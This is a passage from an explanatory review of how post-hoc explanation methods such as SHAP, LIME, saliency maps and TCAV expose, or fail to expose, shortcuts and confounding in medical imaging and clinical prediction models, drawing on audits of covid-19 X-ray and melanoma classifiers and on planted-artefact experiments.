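where $z$ is an altered copy and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches and blanks out different combinations of them.

In the asthma example, applying LIME to the log-odds would give an asthmatic a coefficient of about −0.22, whereas the SHAP value is −0.20. Both are correct, but they differ because LIME compares having asthma with not having it, while SHAP compares this patient with the average patient, who has a 10% chance of having it. Unlike SHAP's attributions, LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction. The two methods are still closely related, since Kernel SHAP uses LIME's fitting procedure with weights derived from the Shapley formula. LIME usually limits the number of features in its formula, so it too can leave out asthma.

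### Heatmaps

For an image model, the features are pixels, and the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the image according to how much each pixel mattered. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. This can mislead when the model is almost certain, because slightly changing any one pixel then barely changes the output.

Expected Gradients, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, gets around this by starting from a different image. It blends a reference image $x'$ gradually into the patient's image $x$ and measures the sensitivity along the way. The score for pixel $i$ is

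$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the reference image) to 1 (the patient's image), and the average covers many reference images. DeGrave and colleagues used X-rays of patients without covid-19 as references, so their heatmaps show what distinguishes an image from those. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, until it reaches the pixels.

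Grad-CAM works with one of the network's last layers, which contains many coarse grids, or feature maps, each marking where a certain visual pattern occurs. The method measures how strongly the output depends on each grid, averages that over the grid's squares to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and adds up the grids $A^k$:

$$L = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

It then stretches the result over the original image. In a common design the grid is only 7 by 7 squares, which can pick out part of a lung but not outline a thin chest drain.

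All of these heatmaps show which part of an image mattered to the model, but not which feature of that part. If a heatmap highlights the area around a collapsed lung that also contains a drain, the radiologist can't tell whether the model relied on the collapse or the drain.

### Concepts, altered images and past patients

With TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a person first has to name something to test, such as the rulers that doctors lay beside skin lesions. She collects images with and without rulers and runs them through the network. She then fits a straight boundary between the two sets of internal activations at one layer. The direction $h$ that crosses the boundary at right angles represents "ruler". For each test image, the method calculates the sensitivity

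$$s(x) = \nabla_a f\bigl(a(x)\bigr) \cdot h$$

which is positive if moving the activations $a(x)$ a little towards "ruler" raises the score for melanoma. The TCAV score is the proportion of images with a positive sensitivity. A score near 0.5 means that "ruler" raises the melanoma score about as often as it lowers it. The method is well suited to risks that a clinician can name in advance, but it can't bring up a concept that nobody has thought of.

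To make a counterfactual image, a second network learns to alter a photograph so that the classifier's prediction changes, while keeping the result realistic and close to the original. The doctor compares the two images and describes what changed, so no one has to name a concept first. If the mole in the "malignant" version is darker and more irregular, that is reassuring, but if a ruler has appeared next to it, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut.

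Finally, a method can rank past patients by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how much the prediction would change without a given patient in the training data, usually with an approximation that avoids refitting the model thousands of times. For an asthmatic with a low predicted risk, the list might begin with other asthmatics who survived pneumonia, and their records might mention intensive care. A clinician who read those records would be closer to finding the cause of the fault than one who saw a SHAP value of −0.20. However, this example is hypothetical, and none of the audits below used the method.

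### Covid-19 on chest X-rays

The best evidence that post-hoc explanations find real faults comes from image models, and most of those faults are shortcuts. The evidence for using explanations to find shortcuts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using them to find confounding by treatment.

DeGrave and colleagues examined models that detect covid-19 from X-rays, which they already had reason to distrust. Many developers had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the label perfectly. They trained models in the same way, on 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. They also trained models on a Spanish dataset in which both kinds of image came from the same region.

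An ordinary external test gave the first evidence of a fault. The models from the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tried them on the Spanish images. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

The researchers then used heatmaps to see what the classifiers relied on. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, or arrows, image edges and shoulders. The researchers also trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as one would hope, but they often added or removed side markers as well. This method shows how the two sets of images differ, but a classifier may not use those differences. In this study, the classifiers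 reliably changed their predictions when given the altered images.

To confirm the fault, the team edited images by hand, swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the log-odds of covid-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the log-odds by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Going by the reported p-values, only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. In another negative X-ray, moving the patient's own shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the log-odds by 6.57. Because these figures describe individual images, they show that a marker can change a prediction but not how often it does.

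DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanations before they use such models. But the external test had already exposed the problem, and an earlier study had found that pneumonia models could use text on X-rays. A cautious developer might have thought of swapping the markers without seeing a heatmap. Shoulder position is harder to guess and makes a better case for explanations. Positioning differed between positive and negative patients in both datasets, so a model that relied on it could keep some of its accuracy in the external test and look better than it was.

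A heatmap is of little use if the shortcut is a property of the whole image, because there is no particular region to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that two such properties, sharpness and contrast, predict the label in COVIDx, an open collection of covid-19 X-rays. The researchers found this with a test that involves no explanations.

### Dermatologists and altered skin images

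Skin photographs present the same difficulty, because colour and texture spread across the lesion and the surrounding skin. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images to audit how five classifiers tell melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two classifiers came from academic research, two were smartphone apps, and one was modelled on the winner of a melanoma competition.

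For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on close-up photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and another on ordinary photographs. The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each original. The technique the team started from could also change features that didn't affect the classifier's output, so they modified it to change only those that did. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of images in random order, without knowing which version was which. They had no fixed list of features and could describe any difference in their own words.

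The malignant version usually had a darker lesion, which was the most common difference and one that a dermatologist would expect. But the background skin often changed too, with more or fewer brown spots, more or less hair, a different texture or a pinker tint. The pink tint often covered the whole picture, which suggested that it came from the lighting or the camera. Dermatologists do not normally use such features to diagnose melanoma. Roxana Daneshjou, a member of the team, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that a classifier had wrongly linked hairiness with the likelihood of melanoma.

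The team confirmed the effect of colour by shifting the tint of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and rerunning the classifiers. A pinker tint lowered one academic classifier's melanoma score by up to 0.17 but raised one app's score, so the same mole could score differently under different lamps. A dermatologist who suspected that lighting mattered still could not have predicted the direction of the effect, because it varied between classifiers.

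The findings about hair and skin texture are less certain. They come only from the counterfactual images, because no reliable technique existed for editing hair or texture without changing something else. In the audit, the malignant versions also often had darker skin around the lesion. This could explain why an earlier study found that these classifiers do worse on dark skin, but the finding is ambiguous because the generators could not separate a darker complexion from dimmer light.

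As with covid-19, an external test had already shown a problem, because all five classifiers did poorly on 282 images from a collection that none of their developers had used. The audit added possible reasons. It also showed that a model that uses the same signs as a doctor isn't necessarily a good one, since one of the apps agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate.

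Other groups have developed the approach further. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a version at Google in which experts from several disciplines review the generated images. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents a tool for slides of cancer tissue. The paper argues that heatmaps can lead researchers to overrate a classifier through confirmation bias. A radiologist who expects to see the lungs highlighted, for example, may well pay less attention to the corners of the image.

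### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Both audits required a lot of visual inspection, and few hospitals could ask two dermatologists to examine thousands of images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) automated part of this work in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They used everyday, non-medical photographs, but two of the faults they found are unusually good examples because nobody seems to have suspected them.

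The team compared a neural network with an older type of classifier. Both recognised objects such as horses, cars and aeroplanes with excellent test accuracy. For horses, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which people using the dataset had overlooked. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model became much less confident that the picture showed a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model classified the car as a horse.

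They found the tag by examining individual heatmaps. To search a whole dataset, they developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which calculates a heatmap for every picture in a class and groups similar heatmaps. A person only has to look at a few examples from each group. For the older model, SpRAy produced four groups of horse pictures, and in two of them the model relied on the source tag.

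SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. Some aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the borders, where the software had added padding to make the pictures square. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They confirmed it by padding the pictures differently, which strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that explanations can lead people to a fault they were not looking for, although recognising a source tag as irrelevant takes no medical knowledge.

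### Reading a network's internal features

SpRAy works best if a shortcut is always in the same place, as a source tag usually is, but a ruler can lie anywhere in a skin photograph. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, therefore also apply the idea to a network's internal features. For each image, they calculate how much each unit in an inner layer contributed to the prediction. They can then group images for which the network used similar units, or units that it used in similar ways. A person examines the unusual groups and decides whether each reflects sound medicine or a shortcut.

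The team tested this on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). On melanoma images, grouping the pixel heatmaps revealed a black circle that the researchers had added, but left the pictures with rulers scattered. Grouping the inner contributions brought the ruler pictures together.

The approach can miss very common shortcuts because they do not look unusual. The researchers added static noise to half of the ECGs from patients with a thickened left heart chamber. The noisy recordings formed a group, but not an outlier. The team did find the noise when they grouped the units, and also when they used another method that describes a network's typical ways of reaching a prediction.

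The researchers examined the groups themselves and already knew most of the faults. They had planted one in each dataset, and earlier work had described others, such as rulers, sticking plasters and pacemakers. The results therefore show that the method can recover known shortcuts, which is easier than discovering new ones. A less obvious find was a bluish tint in melanoma images, which Pahde and colleagues treat as an artefact. A dermatologist might want to check this, because a blue-white veil over a lesion is a recognised sign of melanoma. Deciding whether an unusual group is a fault can take as much medical judgement as reading the curves of an interpretable model.

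The team tested for the planted faults without relying on explanations, by adding the artefact to every test image or ECG and running the models again. The last two columns below show how often a model wrongly predicted the disease that had appeared with the artefact in training.

| Data | Planted artefact and share of the diseased training cases that had it | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, artefact added | False positives, clean | False positives, artefact added |
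|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Black circle, 20% of melanomas | 0.87 | 0.28 | 2% | 85% |
| Endoscopy | Timestamp, 10% of diseased cases | 0.97 | 0.60 | 2% | 48% |
| Chest X-ray | Extra brightness, 10% of enlarged hearts | 0.81 | 0.42 | 9% | 73% |
| ECG | Static noise, 50% of thickened left chambers | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0% | 43% |

An artefact in only a tenth of the diseased cases caused a serious fault. Accuracy on ECGs hardly fell, presumably because it covers 23 conditions and the noise mainly affected one. Someone who looked only at accuracy would not know that the model now gave a false diagnosis to 43% of people without a thickened chamber.

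### Correcting the model

Once someone finds a shortcut, the developers need to know which images contain it. Pahde and colleagues fit a direction $h$ to a few known examples, as in TCAV, and rank the remaining images by how far their activations point in that direction. A person checks the highest-ranked images and adds any new examples, and the program fits the direction again. This process found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. How well the ranking works depends on the layer. In one chest X-ray model, it separated images with and without pacemakers with an AUC of 0.98 at a late layer but only 0.70 at an early one.

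The developers can then retrain the model with a penalty for using the shortcut. One version adds a term to the usual measure of error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\nabla_a f \cdot h\bigr)^2$$

The added term is large when the output is sensitive to the shortcut's direction, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Another method requires less computation. Instead of retraining the model, it subtracts a multiple of the shortcut's direction $h$ from the activations $a$ at each prediction, giving $a' = a - \lambda h$, with $\lambda$ chosen separately for each image.

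In tests on one common type of network, retraining with the penalty worked best, bringing accuracy on images with the artefact close to that on clean images. Subtraction was less dependable. In another type of network, subtracting the brightness direction greatly reduced accuracy on normal chest X-rays, probably because it also removed information about the heart.

With skin images in that second network, the explanation-based measures showed less reliance on the black circle after subtraction than after any other correction, but accuracy on images with the circle was still poor. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the model had lost its shortcut without learning anything to replace it. A developer who checked the repair only with heatmaps and TCAV scores would have thought that it had worked.

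*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares further methods. One task is to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays when the patient's sex is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. A simple remedy is to rebalance the data by showing the model the rarer combinations more often, such as women with fluid if most patients with fluid are men. Another is to split the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and one for sex, and to penalize any overlap in the information they carry. Combining the two methods worked best and was more robust than rebalancing alone.

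All of these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first, and they assume that the model should ignore it. That assumption is right for a ruler or a timestamp, but not for asthma in the pneumonia models, where asthma should raise the predicted risk.

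## When do post-hoc explanations miss a fault or raise a false alarm?

The audits of X-ray and skin models show that explanations can lead people to real faults, but not how often explanations miss them, because nobody knows how many faults those models had. To find out, researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether an explanation method reveals it. They also train models without the fault to see whether the method falsely indicates one.

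### A planted tag, stripe or blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used two medical tasks, sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development and grading arthritis in knee X-rays. They also used photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

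To make sure that a model had really learned the planted signal, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that had no tag and that the model placed in some other class, added the tag, and counted how many moved into the tag's class:

$$\text{score} = P\bigl(\hat y(x_{\text{tag}}) = j \,\big|\, \hat y(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $x_{\text{tag}}$ is image $x$ with the tag added, and $j$ is the class that had the tag in training. If the model places 100 untagged hand images in other age groups and the tag moves 90 of them into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

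They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model in three ways.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | The method marks the tag for a tester who looks for it |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model against sound model, both on untagged images | A tester who sees only untagged images gets no warning |
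| False alarm | Sound model against faulty model, both on tagged images | The sound model seems to use the tag too |

The scores are values of the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 if they are identical. The paper's rule of thumb is that 0.2–0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

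| Heatmap method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

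All four methods start from how sensitive the output is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the actual image, and Guided Backprop discards negative values on the way back through the network.

A tester who knew about the tag could find it in the heatmaps, though less easily on knees, where three of the methods scored about 0.5. The heatmaps would have given little help in finding the blur, even to a tester who had blurred images and knew where to look, because no method scored above 0.21 on hands or 0.31 on knees.

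The false alarms are more worrying than that table suggests. Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps from the sound models, which ignored the tag, with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On tagged hands, the sound models scored 0.56 with the gradient and 0.61 with Guided Backprop, against 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty models. On knees, SmoothGrad gave 0.48 for the sound models and 0.49 for the faulty ones, so a radiologist who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

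### When nobody knows what to look for

The paper's main claim is that these methods can't reliably expose a signal the tester doesn't suspect. The cause-for-concern scores support this only weakly. A high score would mean that the faulty and sound models produce similar heatmaps, but three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.39 on X-rays with the tag. By the paper's rule of thumb, these scores indicate weak similarity, so the heatmaps differed quite a lot.

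That doesn't make the heatmaps useful either, because two sound models that start training from different random numbers might produce heatmaps that differ just as much. The paper gives no score for such a pair. The fault would have left a clear trace if two sound models scored 0.8, but no visible trace if they also scored 0.35. A tester also has only one model's heatmap, with none from a sound version of the model to compare it with.

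Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a further problem with the cause-for-concern measure. They tested it on artificial heatmaps for a toy task of telling hearts from ovals. Ideal heatmaps, designed to reveal a planted stripe as clearly as possible, scored 0.991, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996, so a perfect method scored almost exactly as badly as a useless one. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity of almost zero for two random images, so the scores must depend a good deal on how one draws and scales the noise.

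Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a program learns to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. They trained 100 models of each kind, used explanations from 140 of them to train the program, and tested it on explanations from the other 60. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the program was right 80% of the time when the planted artefact was a square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat guessing even on images that had no artefact and belonged to an unaffected class. On a second set of toy images, it often reached 100% accuracy, although the researchers could see nothing in the heatmaps of such images that would reveal the fault to a person.

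So a heatmap can contain a trace of a fault that nobody can see in it. A hospital probably could not use that trace, because the program had learned from 70 models with exactly that fault, while someone inspecting a new model does not know which fault to look for.

A tester may also miss a model's reliance on a tag simply because none of the X-rays she inspects has one. If 10% of the images have the tag and she inspects 20 heatmaps, the chance that she sees at least one tag is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If only 1% have it, the chance is 18%. The cause-for-concern measure covers only the case in which she sees none, so it is a harsher test than many real inspections. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on horse pictures without looking for it, but about a fifth of the pictures had one.

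Other forms of explanation depend on the same luck. TCAV tests concepts that a person supplies. Adebayo and colleagues used it to detect the tag and the stripes when they supplied those as concepts, but had trouble with the blur. When they supplied only parts of the hand, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and sound models. They also tried a technique that cuts images into pieces and proposes the pieces as concepts, so that a person doesn't have to supply them. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

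Ranking training images by their influence could even make the faulty model look better. One common check is whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image. Every tagged training image belonged to one class, so the list for a tagged test image from that class looked consistent, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of "illusory confidence". A tester would notice the fault only by picking a tagged image and seeing that the listed images also had tags.

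### Two hundred people and a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that the model might rely on planted signals. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The model they rated identified dog breeds, and the paper doesn't mention any medical training among them, so the study is only indirect evidence about clinicians. The median ratings were as follows.

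| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who used TCAV did so with one; their median was 2. This fits the earlier *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), in which every training picture of a bird had a sky background and every one of a dog had a bamboo forest. The heatmaps highlighted the background, yet users did not convincingly reject the model.

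The table also contains weak evidence that explanations may have made people slightly uneasy about the faulty model. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4, whereas people who had neither an explanation nor a warning gave both a 4. But this is only a one-point difference between medians, and people who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

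These methods therefore work best for risks that a clinician can name beforehand, such as a model that uses hospital tags. But developers need explanations least for those risks, and the spurious score is a better test for a tag because it wouldn't flag a model that ignores the tag. The evidence for these methods is weakest for risks that a clinician would recognise only once shown them.

### Tests in which explanations did better

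Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with chest X-rays. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart and added an artefact (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a dark area across the lower part of the image) to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion. The AUC rose with the proportion and came close to 1 when every positive image had the artefact, so relying on the artefact raised the usual score.

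Each explanation's score was the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the 10% it marked most strongly. A second test checked whether the explanation changed when the artefact was added to an image. SHAP did best of the five post-hoc methods. It was extremely good at finding tags but did poorly on the bright lines. This is probably because SHAP assigns importance to whole patches of the image, and a small tag fits inside one patch while a thin line crosses many. Guided Backprop's scores were similar whether or not the model used the artefact.

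This contradicts Adebayo and colleagues less than it seems to. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, and Sun and colleagues knew where the artefact was when they scored the heatmaps. Sun and colleagues also used only images in which adding or removing the artefact changed the predicted class, where its influence is strongest. Nobody had to look at a heatmap and realise that something was wrong, and Sun and colleagues say that experiments with people would be the ultimate test.

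The most balanced results came from an interpretable model, Attri-Net. It draws a map for each disease showing which parts of the image count for or against that disease, then calculates its prediction from the map with logistic regression. For the bright lines, it was the only method whose maps a person could understand. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), adds a global explanation, a typical map for each disease. The researchers put the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays with enlarged hearts, and the words were clearly legible in the map for that disease. They were also faintly visible in the map for fluid in the lungs, although the researchers had not added the text for that condition, presumably because the two conditions often occur together.

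A radiologist could notice a room number in that map without having been told about it or having first come across a tagged X-ray. That is much closer to what a clinician needs for a risk that she can only recognise when she sees it. However, the text is an easy case. A ruler that lies in a different place in every picture might disappear from a typical map, as it did from the grouped heatmaps of Pahde and colleagues. When they grouped internal features instead, they did recover noise that had been planted in heart recordings at no particular location, so the failure on blur may be partly a limit of pixel heatmaps.

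### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

In these results, Guided Backprop repeatedly scores best at finding a known tag and worst on false alarms. An older experiment suggests why. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This removes what the network learned about the task, so its heatmap should change greatly. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps did change, but those from Guided Backprop and a hybrid called Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same.

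Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. On handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit. The researchers compare the method to an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a model. A heatmap may likewise look convincing to a radiologist because it traces the ribs and the heart, whatever the network has learned.

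Integrated gradients failed in a subtler way. The method multiplies the model's sensitivity to each pixel by that pixel's difference from a blank image, so the outline of the picture carries over into the heatmap. After randomisation, the bird in one test picture was still recognisable, but the positive and negative values were scrambled. Someone would have had to check the signs, not just which pixels were bright, to see that the explanation had changed completely.

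Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the earlier results were partly due to the tasks. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, a trained network and an untrained one may both highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image combined two objects, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

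So Guided Backprop depends at least partly on the model. But the chest X-ray results of Sun and colleagues, which do not rely on randomised weights, also support the original criticism. Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that a heatmap is accurate, since the heatmap can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the model does.

### A signal with no visible location

Networks can detect signals in medical images that people can't see. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from these images, which radiologists do not know how to do. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including those from other hospitals, and between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans.

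The researchers tested whether body mass index or the distribution of diseases could explain how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 and the distribution of diseases with 0.61, both far below the networks' performance. The networks could predict race from many separate parts of the image, and they kept much of this ability on images filtered so heavily that people no longer recognised them as X-rays. Because the information is so spread out, a heatmap can't isolate one region as its source, and a radiologist who looked at the right pixels wouldn't recognise the information in them.

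This shows that information about race is available to a network trained to detect pneumonia, and that an ordinary-looking heatmap over the lungs would not rule out its use. It doesn't show that the network uses race. A clinician could still identify the risk in advance, since unequal treatment by race is an old problem in medicine. She could ask the developers to compare the model's error rates between racial groups, which would be more informative than looking at more heatmaps.

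### Different answers for the same prediction

Heatmap methods can disagree about the same network, as the chest X-ray experiments showed. Explanation methods can also disagree on tables of patient data, and sometimes each answer is correct by its own method's definition. Suppose a hospital treats all its ventilated patients, and no others, on ward 7. A model adds 2 to the log-odds of death for ventilated patients and ignores the ward. Half of the patients are ventilated, so the average contribution is 1, and SHAP divides the remaining 1 among a ventilated patient's features.

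A version of SHAP that treats the features as independent correctly gives all the credit to the ventilator and none to the ward, but it has to run the model on made-up patients who are ventilated outside ward 7. Another version uses only combinations that occur in the data. In those combinations, each feature determines the other, so whichever is added first gets all the credit. SHAP averages over both orders, so each feature gets 0.5.

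A doctor who reads the second explanation will think the model has learned a ward number as a shortcut, which is a false alarm. Suppose a different model does use the ward number and ignores the ventilator. The second version of SHAP again gives 0.5 to each, so it cannot distinguish the two models. The difference will matter if the hospital moves its ventilators to ward 3.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and compared popular explanation methods on several datasets. The methods often disagreed, for example about which features mattered most, and the data scientists often resolved these disagreements with rules of thumb. They could therefore choose the explanation that looks most plausible rather than the one most faithful to the model. Misleading explanations can arise by accident, but a developer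 can also deliberately build a model that produces innocent-looking ones.

### What an attribution cannot tell anyone

Choosing the best method won't solve everything, because some questions can't be answered by any method in a whole family. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sums of the attributions for each model.

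The sodium curve described earlier, in which the risk of death starts to fall above a blood sodium of 150, makes a good illustration. Take two invented additive models. In the first, sodium adds 0.4 to the log-odds (relative to the average patient) at 150 and 0.6 at 155. In the second, it also adds 0.4 at 150 but only 0.1 at 155, because the model has learned the effect of treatment. Very few patients have such high values, so the averages are practically the same. For a patient at 150, the SHAP value is

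$$\phi_{\text{sodium}} = f_{\text{sodium}}(150) - \overline{f}_{\text{sodium}} = 0.4$$

in both models. A doctor who sees 0.4 will probably assume that more sodium means more risk. In the second model, the predicted risk would fall if the patient got worse, and nothing in the attribution gives that away.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is a general problem. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, two models can have the same attributions for a patient but behave in opposite ways for slightly different patients. In the worst case, using attributions to infer that behaviour, or to decide whether a model relies on a spurious feature, is no better than guessing.

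The theorems describe the worst case. They don't show how often real medical models behave like this, and SHAP values may well be informative about most of them. The theorems don't cover LIME because it isn't complete, but lacking completeness is hardly an advantage. They also apply only to the attributions for one input. A plot of SHAP values for thousands of patients could reveal the fall above 150 if enough patients had measurements in that range.

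As a remedy, the paper also suggests deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In the sodium example, a developer could keep the rest of the patient's record fixed, enter each whole-number sodium value from 150 to 155, and see how the prediction changes. This takes a few seconds, but someone has to think of testing sodium first.

### Faithful explanations that people misread

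An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead, because people tend to read it as an account of what causes the disease. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, using simulated patients so that they knew the true causes of the disease. They trained a model on 20,000 of these patients to diagnose kidney disease in hospital from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model had an AUC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched the observed rates well. They then plotted its SHAP values.

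Smoking came last in the plot, although it causes kidney disease in the simulation by raising blood pressure. The model already had each patient's blood pressure as an input, so smoking added little to its predictions. Someone who read the plot as a list of causes would conclude that smoking hardly matters.

Age appeared to lower the risk, although the simulation was built so that age raised it. This happened because all the patients were in hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 old people and 50 of 1,000 young people have kidney disease, and that all of those with the disease go to hospital. Another 360 of the old people and 38 of the young are in hospital for other reasons. Kidney disease then affects 100 of the 460 old patients in hospital, or 22%, and 50 of the 88 young ones, or 57%. Youth is therefore a valid warning sign when the model is used to diagnose patients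 who are already in hospital.

Clinicians may not recognise a dangerous pattern from an explanation alone. "Age lowers the risk of kidney disease" looks as absurd as "asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia", but removing the age term would make the hospital model worse, while keeping the asthma term might lead a doctor to send home patients who are at high risk of dying. To tell the two cases apart, the doctor has to know how the patients got into the data, what care they received and which decision the model will guide, none of which is included in a list of SHAP values.

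In the simulation, insulin had no effect on kidney disease, but it had the strongest association with the model's prediction. The model's inputs did not include diabetes, which causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Carriero and colleagues point out that the same misunderstanding would arise with a fully readable model, because people can understand the calculation and still be wrong about what causes the disease in patients. A patient who learned that insulin had raised her predicted risk might stop taking it, which would not help her kidneys and would probably make her diabetes worse.

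## Do explanations help clinicians reject unsafe recommendations?

A clinician who receives a model's advice about a patient can only follow it or overrule it; she can't repair the model. An explanation helps her if it makes her more likely to overrule bad advice without making her more likely to overrule good advice.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes how explanations are meant to help clinicians reject unsafe recommendations. The model gives an unsafe recommendation along with an explanation. The clinician notices that the explanation is deficient, or that nothing in it justifies such odd advice, and so rejects the recommendation. For example, a model might recommend sending home an asthmatic with pneumonia and list asthma among its reasons. The doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia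 more dangerous, so she admits the patient.

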